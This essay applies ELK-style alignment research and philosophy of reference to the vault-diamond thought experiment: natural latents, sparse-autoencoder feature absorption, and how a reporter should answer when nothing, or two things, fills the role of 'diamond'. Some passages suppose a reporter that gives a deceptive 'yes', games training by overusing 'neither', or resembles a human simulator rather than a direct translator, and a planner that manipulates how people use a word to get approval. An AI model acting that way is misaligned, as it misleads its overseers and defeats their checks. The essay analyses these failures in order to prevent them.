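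Christiano and colleagues give a similar example of mismatched ontologies, in which people think in terms of rigid bodies, Newtonian fluids and "complicated stuff we don't quite understand", while an AI thinks in terms of atoms and the void. This AI would be wrong to say that there are no diamonds because there are only atoms, since an arrangement of atoms can fill the role of "diamond". Christiano and colleagues find deep physical mismatches like this one useful to think about but unlikely. If one did occur, they would expect the translation to be relatively easy to find.

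Arbital points out that the problem can arise without new physics. A realistic AI would describe the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything more fundamental than quarks. The programmers' rule for finding diamonds could then fail even though the AI's beliefs about physics hadn't changed.

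A more detailed model can also raise questions that didn't arise with the old concept, such as whether a crystal of carbon-14 is a diamond. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the common form of carbon, but it forms the same chemical bonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, so the crystal is a diamond under that definition. A stricter definition could require exactly six neutrons, which would exclude the roughly 1% of natural carbon atoms that have seven. The diamond on the pedestal would still count as one, but about 5% of its atoms (1 − 0.99⁵) would be left out, because an atom counts towards the amount of diamond only if it and its four neighbours all qualify.

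This difference is harmless for most questions about the vault, but it can be serious for other concepts. Arbital compares the isotope question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will either include or exclude chimpanzees, and that choice is partly a decision about what we value.

### Predicting people without representing their beliefs

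Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that reasons at a higher level of abstraction than people do. It makes long-term predictions using alien principles about memes and sociology that never refer to individual people's preferences or beliefs. Suppose such an AI correctly predicts that a rumour about a failing bank will spread through a town, and that a woman called Anna will repeat it to her neighbour. Someone then asks the AI whether Anna believes the rumour.

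Anna might believe what she says, or she might be repeating it to fit in. If the AI's variables would have different values in the two cases, her belief is spread over the social variables and a reporter could work it out. If they would all have the same values, nothing in the model distinguishes belief from repetition, but it would be wrong to conclude that she has no belief.

Christiano and colleagues say that the alien principles can be translated into predictions about individuals, and that the AI ought to predict well what individuals say. They therefore don't present their example as a case of silence. They worry that training would produce the human simulator instead of the real mapping. But even if the AI can predict Anna's words, there may be no real mapping to her beliefs, and easy training cases, in which people mostly say what they believe, wouldn't show whether there is one.

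In the extreme case, the model is a giant lookup table that lists the right footage for every sequence of actions. It would predict perfectly without representing anything that happens between the actions and the footage. Arbital considers arbitrary programs that successfully predict an AI's sensory data, and says that no general rule leads from such a program to a statement about diamonds. For example, one program might simulate a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilization makes the predictions. To find out about diamonds, we would have to decode the civilization's thoughts and look for the concept "(if any)" that resembles ours.

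Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level. For instance, a network might mix its beliefs about objects with its rules for how to think, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations. My test would be difficult to apply to such a network because the test assumes that we can identify the model's variables.

### When a counterpart has to exist

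In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell prove that, under certain conditions, one observer's concept must have a counterpart in another's model. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob. In our case, Alice could be the person asking about the diamond and Bob the AI. Each has a model of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each model contains a latent, a variable that the observer infers instead of observing directly. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ.

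They make two assumptions:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- Mediation: each latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Once Alice knows the value of Λᴬ, seeing *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂, and the same holds for Bob and Λᴮ. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).

A latent may also satisfy redundancy, which means that each observation alone determines the latent's value, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. We can estimate it precisely from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one part from the details of another.

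According to their main theorem, Alice can be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must capture everything the two observations share. When each observation determines Λᴬ, its value is part of what they share, so Bob's latent determines it too. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation because someone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Bob could also use *X*₂ by the same reasoning. If Λᴬ has to be a function of Bob's latent in both cases, each observation must determine Λᴬ, which is redundancy.

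Suppose there is a 50% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal in the vault, and two cameras each take a picture. Leaving fakes aside for now, each picture correctly shows whether the diamond is there, along with some random flicker of its own. Alice's latent, *D*, is whether the diamond is there. Each picture determines *D*, and the flicker in one picture is independent of the flicker in the other, so *D* is a natural latent. If Bob's latent explains why the cameras agree, it also determines whether the diamond is there, however strange his concepts may be.

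Now suppose that each camera gives the wrong result 10% of the time, independently of the other. *D* still satisfies mediation, but a single picture no longer determines it. Alice has one bit of uncertainty about *D* before seeing any pictures and about 0.47 bits after seeing one. Bob can use the left picture as his latent and predict that the right one will agree with it 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), the same figure Alice's model gives. He therefore predicts the pictures as well as she does, but his model has no variable for the diamond, and fixing its only latent doesn't determine whether there is one.

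When redundancy fails, Bob may still use *D*, but this is no longer guaranteed. More observations can approximately restore the guarantee. If each camera takes a batch of nine pictures with independent errors, the majority will be wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 batches. Each batch then leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about *D*. Wentworth and Lorell show that the uncertainty about *D* left after learning Bob's latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that bound is about 0.02 bits, so Bob's latent would have to contain something very close to *D*.

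They work through a similar example with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem is reassuring about ordinary objects that leave traces in many places, but I see three obstacles to relying on it for the vault:

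- Agreement may fail when it matters most. The AI is useful because it predicts better than people do, and it may expect footage that they don't expect.
- If a glass copy would produce the same pictures as the diamond, no picture can determine which of them is on the pedestal. The difference between diamond and glass is then not a natural latent over the pictures.
- The theorem tells us that a function exists, but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two observers still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

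They also say natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂ and the observations are independent once we know this shared value.

Counterparts may still be common, even though they aren't guaranteed. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognize. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced AI systems are unlikely to replace our concepts for things we perceive, such as a particular diamond, with alien ones, but very likely to replace theoretical concepts, such as those of fundamental physics. If this is right, a question about the stone on the pedestal is safer than one about what the stone ultimately consists of.

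### One concept, several components

Researchers have looked for human concepts inside language models, and they often find several parts of a description where they expected one. Many of them use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to redescribe the activity in one layer of the language model. If *a* is the list of numbers that make up this activity, the SAE computes

*h* = σ(*W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ) and *â* = *W*_d*h* + *b*_d,

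where σ sets negative values to zero or does something similar. Each entry of *h* shows how active one component of the SAE is, and each component has its own direction in the space of activity. Training rewards the SAE for making *â* close to *a* and penalizes it for using many components at once. Researchers hope that each component will then correspond to one recognizable concept.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) tested this hope on the language model Gemma-2-2B with a simple task, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE, they found two components for words that begin with L, one that responded to the lowercase letter and one that responded to the capital. This is feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several components. They don't consider it a serious problem here, since both parts are easy to recognize. But according to *Tree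 SAE* (2026), splitting gets worse as SAEs get larger.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a component that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of true cases a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Yet the component was inactive for the word "short", which the language model could spell. A component for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first component's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

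Chanin and colleagues tested whether this contribution mattered by switching off the "short" component. This had a much larger effect on the model's choice of first letter than switching off any other component. When they first removed the part of the component that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. They tested hundreds of SAEs on language models and found absorption in every one.

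An engineer looking for the concept "diamond" in a model might find separate components for diamonds in rings and diamonds in drill bits, but none for diamonds in general. Or she might find a "diamond" component that is inactive for one famous stone because that stone has its own component. In both cases, a combination of components could still give the answer.

Comparing components one at a time can make such a combination hard to see. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized case in which one SAE has a single component and another splits that component's activity among several, each active on different inputs. If a part accounts for a fraction *p* of the original component's squared activity, its similarity to the original is √*p*. Four equal parts would each have a similarity of only 0.5, even though together they do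 everything the original did.

Even if an SAE divides a concept among several components, the language model itself may not. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish the SAE's components from features, which are properties of the language model that components may capture. They call the components latents, but Wentworth and Lorell use that word in a different sense. They cite earlier findings that SAEs trained in the same way on the same data learn different features, and that SAEs of different sizes don't reveal one standard set of units. If two SAEs divide the same network differently, the network can't be the cause of the difference.

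Chanin and colleagues showed that an SAE can create the problem even when the features in the data are distinct. They built artificial data from four known features, each with its own direction. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of cases, appear only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE now learned one component for cases with both features and another for cases with only the more common one. These two components reconstruct the data as well as one component per feature would, but an average of 0.25 are active per case instead of 0.30. The SAE's penalty on active components therefore favored the wrong description.

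Other work suggests the same caution. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the training of SAEs that penalizes spreading one feature over redundant components, and presents it as a way to reduce splitting and absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how an SAE may have separate components for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, even if the language model uses the general concept of punctuation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that an SAE can do well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

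In the case of "short", I think the evidence suggests that the SAE split the concept, not the language model. The effect of the "short" component on spelling depended on the same "starts with S" direction that the main component followed, so the model may well have been using one direction for both. A search of that SAE for a single component would have found one that missed "short", but a search of the model's activity for a direction might have found one that covered the whole concept.

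## What to answer when nothing fills the role

Suppose the engineer has ruled out the other explanations, and the predictor's model does imply that nothing anywhere fits the role of "diamond" or comes close enough to count. For example, suppose diamonds are a hoax. The "diamond" on the pedestal is an image from a hidden projector, and so is every other diamond people have admired behind glass. People take diamonds to be hard stones that a thief can carry off, so we can assume a patch of light isn't a diamond. The vault's owner, who doesn't know about the hoax, asks, "Is the diamond in the vault?"

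If nothing fits the concept of the diamond, no thief has it, but it isn't safe on its pedestal either. Whether "no" is a correct answer to "Is the diamond safe?" depends on what a sentence means when its subject doesn't exist, and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than a century.

### False, or neither true nor false

In 1905, Bertrand Russell proposed that a sentence about "the" so-and-so claims, among other things, that there is exactly one. Write *D*(*x*) for "*x* is a diamond that belongs to the owner" and *V*(*x*) for "*x* is in the vault". On Russell's view, "the diamond is in the vault" means

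∃*x* (*D*(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* (*D*(*y*) → *y* = *x*) ∧ *V*(*x*)),

or in words, "the owner has exactly one diamond, and it is in the vault". Nothing satisfies *D*, so the sentence is false and the correct answer is "no".

The denial "the diamond is not in the vault" has two readings. If "not" covers the whole formula, which logicians call wide scope, the denial means that it isn't the case that the owner has exactly one diamond and it is in the vault, and this is true. If "not" covers only *V*(*x*), which they call narrow scope, the denial means that the owner has exactly one diamond and it is somewhere else, and this is false.

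The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that Russell had misdescribed how people use such sentences. *Experimenting with the king of France* (Abrusán and Szendrői, 2013) explains that Strawson felt "squeamish" about calling "the king of France is bald" false. He thought the sentence presupposes that France has a king and doesn't assert it. On his view, since France has no king, the question of whether the sentence is true or false doesn't arise, and the reporter should answer "neither".

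A third approach is free logic, which drops ordinary logic's assumption that every name refers to something. In negative free logic, every simple sentence with an empty name is false. (A simple sentence applies a predicate to one or more names, without words such as "not" or "if".) If *d* is a name for the diamond, *V*(*d*) is false and ¬*V*(*d*) is true.

This agrees with Russell that the answer is "no", and ¬*V*(*d*) has only one reading. But a similar ambiguity returns when we decide which predicates are simple. "The diamond is outside the vault" is false if "outside the vault" is a simple predicate, but true if it is shorthand for "not in the vault". The answer the owner gets would then depend on a decision about vocabulary that she has never heard of.

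The free logic that Lewis adopts in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* comes from the logician Dana Scott. Lewis wants to avoid systems that give every empty name an arbitrary "null" object to refer to, because he thinks we must take seriously the possibility that a theory's words name nothing. A reporter that used such a system might be unable to say that the diamond doesn't exist. Scott's system has four main features:

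1. An empty name refers to nothing among the things under discussion.
2. A simple sentence with an empty name is either true or false, depending on the predicate and the other names in it. We may stipulate that all such sentences are false, but we don't have to.
3. "*a* is identical to *b*" is true if both names are empty, and false if only one is.
4. Replacing one empty name with another doesn't change whether a sentence is true, except in special contexts such as "it is a law that...". If the names couldn't have referred to anything, we can swap them even there.

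In this system, "the diamond is in the vault" can be true or false, depending on how we treat the predicate "is in the vault". It is guaranteed to be false only if we add the optional stipulation. The third feature also makes "caloric is phlogiston" true, since neither exists. This rule may be convenient in a logic, but a chemist who heard that sentence from a reporter would think she had learned something about heat and fire.

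| Sentence | Russell | Strawson | Negative free logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond is in the vault. | false | neither | false |
| The diamond is not in the vault. | true if "not" has wide scope, false if narrow | neither | true |
| There are no diamonds. | true | true | true |

The theories agree only about the last sentence, which the owner didn't ask about.

### Two correct answers and two false conclusions

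Suppose that Russell is right and that the reporter can only say "yes" or "no".

| Question | Correct answer | What the owner concludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the diamond in the vault? | no | Somebody has taken it. |
| Has the diamond left the vault? | no | It is still on the pedestal. |

Both answers are correct, but each leads the owner to a false conclusion. She calls the police or goes to bed depending on which question she happened to ask. If she asks both, she may wrongly decide that the jeweller never delivered the diamond.

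She makes these mistakes because people who deny a sentence normally still take its presuppositions for granted. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, Yablo gives the example of somebody who says, "I don't have to pick up my guru after all." This still implies that the speaker has a guru, and a surprised listener could reply, "Hold on, you have a guru?" Yablo traces the point to the logician Gottlob Frege, who considered the sentence "whoever discovered the elliptic form of the planetary orbits died in misery". People would ordinarily deny this by saying that the discoverer did not die in misery. Nobody would take the denial to mean that either the discoverer did not die in misery or there was no discoverer. In Russell's terms, people usually hear "not" with narrow scope, but the reporter's "no" is correct only with wide scope.

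Some experimental evidence supports this. Abrusán and Szendrői gave 33 native English speakers what looked like a trivia quiz, in which they could answer "true", "false" or "can't say". Some of the sentences were about things that don't exist, such as the Pope's wife and the volcanoes of Kent. Thalmann (2025), in *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty*, reports that for sentences like "the king of France is not bald", the most popular choice was "false", at 44.9%, which is the right answer if "not" has narrow scope.

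It is weak evidence, though. Thalmann finds the instructions contradictory, because a quiz tests knowledge, but the participants read that there were no right or wrong answers. The quiz also had no comparison sentences to show how people answer when they do feel squeamish.

### Missing subjects that seem plainly false

Strawson noticed that "neither true nor false" isn't always a convincing answer. In one example Yablo quotes, a seller tells a buyer that the lodger next door has offered twice as much, but there is no lodger. The buyer can reply, "That's false." Saying that the question of truth doesn't arise would be a lame defence for the seller. Strawson also admitted that "the exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" seems false. He thought this was because the sentence is about the exhibition, whereas "the king of France is bald" is about the king.

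This doesn't easily explain why "the king of France is sitting in that chair" also seems false, as the linguist Peter Lasersohn observed. The sentence appears to be about the king, but anyone can look at the chair and see that he isn't in it. Another linguist, Kai von Fintel, turned this observation into a general rule. Listeners pretend that the presupposition is true, adjust their other beliefs, and check whether the sentence still comes out false. Holton (2005), in *Presupposition and Empty Names*, builds up the rule in stages. If π is the presupposition, the final version is as follows:

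1. Give up the belief that π is false, and any belief that is logically incompatible with π.
2. Give up anything you believed only because π was false. Make an exception if you could confirm it by examining a relevant object without also showing that π is false.
3. Add π and everything that now follows logically.
4. If the sentence is certain to be false given what you now believe, reject it as false.

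Step 2 is complicated because each part of it handles a different example. Suppose someone has examined every existing king and found that none is bald. If he kept the belief that no king is bald, he would have to reject "the king of France is bald" as false. The exception handles "the king of France is on a state visit to Australia this week", which seems false even to people who know nothing about current events in Australia. They could in principle look at Australia and see that he isn't there. Without the final condition, anyone could examine France, find that it has no king, and use that to reject every sentence about the king of France.

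We can apply the rule to the vault, with π as "the owner has exactly one diamond". Someone who knows about the hoax believes that the vault contains only a pedestal, some cameras and a projector. Examining the vault would confirm this without showing that there are no diamonds elsewhere, so he keeps the belief when he adds π. He therefore rejects "the diamond is in the vault" as false. But nothing he could examine would show whether the diamond is flawless, so "the diamond is flawless" remains neither true nor false.

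His revised beliefs also imply that the diamond is somewhere else. This does him no harm, because he is only pretending that it exists. But the owner really believes π, so if the reporter tells her "no", the reasoning that makes this answer sound right to an informed listener will lead her to believe that the diamond was stolen.

Holton points out that where the king would be if he existed doesn't matter under von Fintel's rule. The chair might be the French throne, in which case he might well be sitting in it. Likewise, if the owner's diamond existed, it would probably be in the vault she built for it, but "the diamond is in the vault" is still false under the rule.

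Schoubye (2009), in *Descriptions, truth value intuitions, and questions*, objects that "the king of France wants to steal your car" seems false too, although we can't examine the wishes of someone who doesn't exist. He argues that these judgments depend on which question people are trying to answer. In one of his examples, a hairdresser needs bald royals for a fashion show, and an assistant says, "The king of France is bald." Here the sentence seems simply false.

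Schoubye's rule is that a sentence whose subject doesn't exist seems false when three things hold. Listeners can take it as an attempt to answer the current question, it would answer that question if its presuppositions were true, and the question has a true answer. Suppose there is no diamond, and a guard making an inventory wants to know what is in the vault. The true answer is "a pedestal, some cameras and a projector", so "The diamond is in the vault" is a false answer, and answering "no" lets the guard know to leave diamonds off the list. But if the owner wants to know where her diamond is, no answer of the form "it is in such-and-such a place" is true, so the sentence no longer meets Schoubye's third condition for seeming false.

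Yablo similarly writes in *Nonexistence and Aboutness* that "the king of France is bald" is normally impossible to evaluate but false as a description of the bald people. "The diamond is in the vault" could likewise be false as a description of the vault's contents even if it can't be evaluated as a description of the diamond. A reporter would therefore need to know what the asker wants to find out as well as what she said.

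Ordinary speakers seem even more willing than these theorists to call such sentences false. In the trivia quiz, they overwhelmingly chose "false" for every type of sentence without "not". Thalmann showed people grids of symbols and asked them to rate sentences such as "the triangle is directly to the left of the square" on a scale from completely false to completely true. When the grid contained no triangle, they rated these sentences much like plainly false ones.

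This supports "no" as a verdict on the sentence, but it doesn't show that "no" is a good reply to the owner. Thalmann's participants could see that there was no triangle, and most people who took the quiz presumably knew that France has no king, whereas the owner thinks she can see a diamond.

### Phlogiston and "dephlogisticated air"

Phlogiston is a real case of this kind. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and that air could absorb only a limited amount of it, which would explain why a candle goes out under a jar. Lewis thinks this theory comes nowhere near being true, so he says that "phlogiston" names nothing. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* also considers the view that phlogiston is something or other but we have no hope of finding out what, which Lewis clearly regards as absurd.

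His verdict on a related phrase is less definite. In the 1770s, the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well. He took it to be air without phlogiston, which could therefore absorb a great deal of it, and called it "dephlogisticated air". We call it oxygen. The role of Priestley's phrase included at least these claims:

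- It is air that has lost its phlogiston.
- It comes off the red mercury compound when someone heats it.
- Candles burn brightly in it.

Oxygen satisfies the second and third claims but not the first. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis supposes it is indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen or to nothing. This fits his view that the boundary between an imperfect filler and no filler is vague.

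"Candles burn brightly in dephlogisticated air" is true if the phrase refers to oxygen, and false or neither if it refers to nothing, so Lewis's verdict leaves the sentence's truth unsettled. "Dephlogisticated air has lost its phlogiston" isn't true in either case, because oxygen never had any phlogiston to lose. A reporter could therefore refuse to endorse the second sentence without deciding what the phrase refers to.

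The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher thinks instead that different uses of the phrase refer to different things. It refers to oxygen when Priestley is talking about the gas in his jar, and to nothing when he is talking about whatever is left after air loses its phlogiston. On this view, Priestley made many true statements about oxygen even though his theory of burning was wrong. Lewis's verdict applies to the phrase as a whole, so it gives us no reason to treat those statements differently from the ones about phlogiston leaving the air.

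If Kitcher is right, the reporter has to work out what a phrase refers to each time someone uses it. Suppose a chemist asks, "Is there dephlogisticated air in the jar?" The answer is "yes" if she is about to put a mouse in the jar and wants to know whether it can breathe, but "no" if she is testing whether phlogiston has left the air. Likewise, the vault's owner may well be referring to the image when she points at the screen and asks whether the diamond is brighter than yesterday, but she isn't referring to anything when she asks what the diamond would fetch at auction.

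Deciding use by use can mislead the chemist. If she asks about the mouse and hears "yes," she may remember that dephlogisticated air is by definition air without phlogiston and conclude that the air in the jar used to contain some. The phrase referred to oxygen in the reporter's answer but not in her definition, and the answer didn't make that clear. The reporter can prevent this by saying which question it is answering, for example, "The jar contains a gas that the mouse can breathe, but it isn't air that has lost phlogiston." If the context doesn't show which use she intends, Lewis's verdict may be the best available, and the reporter can describe the gas without using her phrase.

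### Four replies to the owner

The reporter could answer the owner in at least four ways. It could say "no" or "neither". It could tell her that there is no such thing as a diamond and then describe what is in the vault. Or it could silently treat her question as one about the nearest substitute, the image, and say "yes". We can compare these replies by what each leads her to believe.

If she hears "no", she will probably believe that her diamond is somewhere else. "No" sounds like a complete answer, so she has no obvious reason to keep asking. She could discover that something is wrong by asking about every other possible place, such as a robber's pack or another country, and hearing "no" each time, but she may have accused somebody of theft by then. The reply is better suited to the guard's inventory, since he only wants to know what to write down.

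If she hears "neither", she avoids both false conclusions in the table. She learns that something is wrong with her question, but not what, because she would hear the same word if the predictor couldn't represent diamonds or if the stone were a borderline case. A more serious objection is that if training penalizes false answers more heavily than unnecessary uses of "neither", a reporter can score well by saying "neither" whenever a question is difficult.

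We can partly answer this objection by penalizing "neither" in easy cases, where people know that the answer is "yes" or "no". The reporter might still misuse "neither" in hard cases, for the same reason that a reporter that does well on easy cases might not be a direct translator. It would also help to make the reporter explain why it says "neither", but that would turn this reply into the next one.

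The third reply might be: "There are no diamonds. What you see on the pedestal is an image from a projector in the ceiling." This reply doesn't give the owner a false belief about a theft, and it tells her what to look for if she wants to check. All three theories in the first table count "there are no diamonds" as true, so the reporter can say it without settling the dispute between Russell and Strawson.

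This reply sounds authoritative even if the reporter has misunderstood the word. A reporter with too strict an idea of diamonds might tell the owner that there are no diamonds because there are only atoms, and she might believe it. Describing what is there helps guard against this. If the reporter says that the object on the pedestal is a hard, clear crystal of carbon, she can reply that this is what she means by a diamond. She can correct a mistake about her own word even if she can't check the vault. The safeguard is weaker when the truth is too strange for her to understand, because she might not recognize a diamond from the reporter's description.

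The last reply, which answers "yes" about the image without saying so, leaves her believing that a valuable stone is safe in her vault. It is also dishonest, since the reporter doesn't believe there is a diamond. Still, people can get by well with answers of this kind. If someone tells an eighteenth-century cook that the kettle is full of caloric, she will sensibly pick it up with a cloth. ARC's intuition about the party also favors substitution, since ARC would like an AI to say "miasma was present" when the guests have caught flu.

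Gupta (1999), in *Meaning and Misconceptions*, examines misconceptions in the way people talk that two familiar approaches to meaning can't explain. The representational approach explains meaning by what words stand for, and the conceptual-role approach explains it by how people reason with words. The cook's case suggests why each might have difficulty. "Caloric" stands for nothing, so what it stands for can't explain why her warning is useful. How she reasons with the word explains why she reaches for a cloth, but it equally supports her belief that she could bottle caloric and save it for the winter. We need some way to separate the parts of her practice that work from the parts that depend on the misconception.

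A reporter that substitutes silently has to make the same separation. "Yes" is safe if everything the owner does next depends only on features that the image shares with a diamond. It will do no harm if she is deciding whether to open the vault to visitors, who come to see something sparkle, but a lot of harm if she uses the diamond as security for a loan. Substituting only when the reporter knows how she will use the answer may not prevent this, because she may not know that herself when she asks, and she could remember the "yes" for years. If the reporter instead tells her that it is answering about an image, she can decide for herself which of her plans still make sense.

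For someone in the owner's position, then, the third reply is the best of the four. Its advantage is smaller when the asker already knows that the presupposition is false, or when a quick answer matters more than an accurate picture of the world, as it does for a cook handling a kettle.

### Acting on "neither"

A person who hears "neither" can ask what it means, but a planner that filters actions automatically needs a rule for handling that answer. Suppose the vault's AI proposes a sequence of actions, the predictor works out the consequences, and the reporter answers "Will the diamond be in the vault afterwards?" The planner discards any sequence that gets a bad answer.

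If the planner allows sequences that get "neither", an empty role disables the filter, because every sequence then gets "neither", including one that opens all the doors and switches off the alarm. A cautious planner would act only on a plain "yes". When the role is empty, this rule blocks every sequence, whether the reporter follows Strawson and says "neither" or follows Russell and says "no".

However, whether the cautious rule is safe depends on how the question is phrased. Suppose the planner instead keeps the sequences for which the reporter answers "no" to "Will a thief have taken the diamond?" If the role is empty and the reporter follows Russell, the answer is always "no", so the planner keeps every sequence. To prevent this, either the question must be phrased so that the owner wants the answer "yes", or the reporter must distinguish "neither" from "no" and the planner must reject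 sequences that get "neither". A separate "neither" is therefore useful to a planner even if Russell is right about what such sentences mean.

The main drawback of the cautious rule is inaction. If nothing fills the role of "diamond", no sequence of actions that leaves the role empty can get a "yes", however sensible. So if a fire breaks out in the vault, the planner will not turn on the sprinklers. The filter doesn't check the consequences of doing nothing.

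The rule also causes problems in ordinary cases if the reporter sometimes answers "neither" by mistake. Suppose it does so for 5% of the sequences that would keep a real diamond safe. This hardly matters if the planner has hundreds of good sequences to choose from. If only one would stop the thief, the planner has a 5% chance of losing it. If there are two and the mistakes are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). But mistakes about a concept are unlikely to be independent. A reporter that wrongly treats the role of "diamond" as empty will answer "neither" for every one of these sequences.

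A simple calculation shows when caution is worth this cost. Let *g* be what the owner gains if an action turns out well and *L* what she loses if it turns out badly, compared with doing nothing. If the action turns out well with probability *p*, it is worth taking on average when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L* / (*g* + *L*).

If a mistake loses 99 times as much as a success gains, the planner should act only when *p* is above 99%. If the gain and the loss are equal, it should act whenever *p* is above 50%, and insisting on a plain "yes" would rule out many worthwhile actions.

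When nothing fills the role, *p* can't be filled in as it stands. The predictor is certain that there is no diamond and has no separate probability that the diamond will be safe. The owner hasn't said what would count as a good outcome in a world without diamonds. She may want to protect the visitors' pleasure, her reputation, or the money she has borrowed. The planner can't work out which from the word "diamond", so it should stop and give her the third reply. She can then set a new goal in words that apply, such as keeping strangers out and the projector running, and the reporter can answer plainly whether a sequence would achieve it.

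The vault also needs instructions for the time before she replies. She could decide in advance that the doors stay locked and that the sprinklers come on if there is a fire. These instructions don't mention diamonds, so they still work if there are no diamonds.

The cautious rule can also give the planner a reason to fill the role itself. If no existing sequence gets a "yes", one that orders a machine to grow a carbon crystal and puts it on the pedestal might. That would be odd but perhaps not harmful. It would be worse if the planner persuaded people to call the projector's images "diamonds" so that the reporter would answer "yes" without any change in the vault. To rule this out, the reporter should interpret "diamond" as the owner and other speakers use the word when she asks the question, not as they would use it after the plan was carried out.

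## What to answer when two things fill the role

Suppose instead that the predictor's model contains two kinds of stone, A and B, that fit everything people believe about diamonds equally well. They differ in ways nobody has noticed, so nothing in how people use the word "diamond" favors one over the other. If the vault contains a stone of kind A and none of kind B, and the owner asks whether there is a diamond in it, should the reporter answer "yes" or "no"?

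Philosophers have often approached this problem through names for single things. Frost-Arnold and Beebe (2020), in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, adapt an example from the philosopher Joseph Camp. Fred buys an ant colony, and the pet shop's owner tells him that every colony has many small ants and only one big one. Fred names the big ant "Charley". His colony has two big ants, Ant A and Ant B, but Fred doesn't know this. Suppose Ant A is eating and Ant B isn't. Is it true that Charley is eating?

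### Does "Charley" name anything?

One answer is that "Charley" names nothing, because a name has to pick out exactly one thing. Lewis held this view about roles that two things fill before he changed his mind. On this view, what Fred says is either false or neither true nor false. Papineau prefers "false" for simple sentences whose subject fails to pick out a unique thing. A drawback is that "Charley is an ant" isn't true, although both candidates are ants, and if all such simple sentences are false, then "Charley is Charley" is false too.

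On this view, the reporter would deny that there is a diamond in the vault even if the shelves were full of both kinds. When diamonds were a hoax, the best reply to the owner was "there are no diamonds", but adding that here wouldn't repair the answer, because she would be right to protest that she is looking at some.

Ordinary speakers don't seem to hold this view. Frost-Arnold and Beebe gave Fred's story to 214 undergraduates and asked them to answer "true", "false", "both", "neither" or "don't know" to sentences such as "Charley is an ant" and "Charley is Ant A". The students treated "Charley" as a name that can refer to one or both of the ants. They also tended to say that Fred speaks truly if he says "Charley is eating" while he watches Ant A eat. But the students knew about both ants and had separate names for them, so their judgments are better evidence about how an informed reporter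 would use the name than about what Fred would understand from the reporter's answer.

### Partial reference

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, Hartry Field (1973) proposed that a word can refer partially to each of several things. His example was "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. Relativity replaces their one quantity with two. A body's proper mass, or rest mass, is the same at any speed. Its relativistic mass increases with speed and equals the proper mass divided by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light.

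Each quantity has a property that Newtonians attributed to mass. Relativistic mass times velocity gives momentum, but only proper mass is the same for every observer. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Field's view, the Newtonians' word "mass" partially refers to both quantities and doesn't determinately refer to either.

A sentence with such a word has several readings. Each reading assigns the word one of the things it partially refers to, and keeps that assignment throughout the sentence. Frost-Arnold and Beebe state Field's rule for truth as follows:

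- The sentence is true if it is true on every reading.
- It is false if it is false on every reading.
- If it is true on some readings and false on others, it is neither true nor false.

Logicians call this method supervaluation. A body with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1 / √(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kg. "Its mass is above 0.9 kg" is true, "its mass is above 2 kg" is false, and "its mass is above 1.1 kg" is neither, because only the relativistic mass is above 1.1 kg. At the speed of a carriage or a cannonball, the two masses differ by far less than anyone in Newton's day could measure, so the word's double reference did no harm to ordinary weighing.

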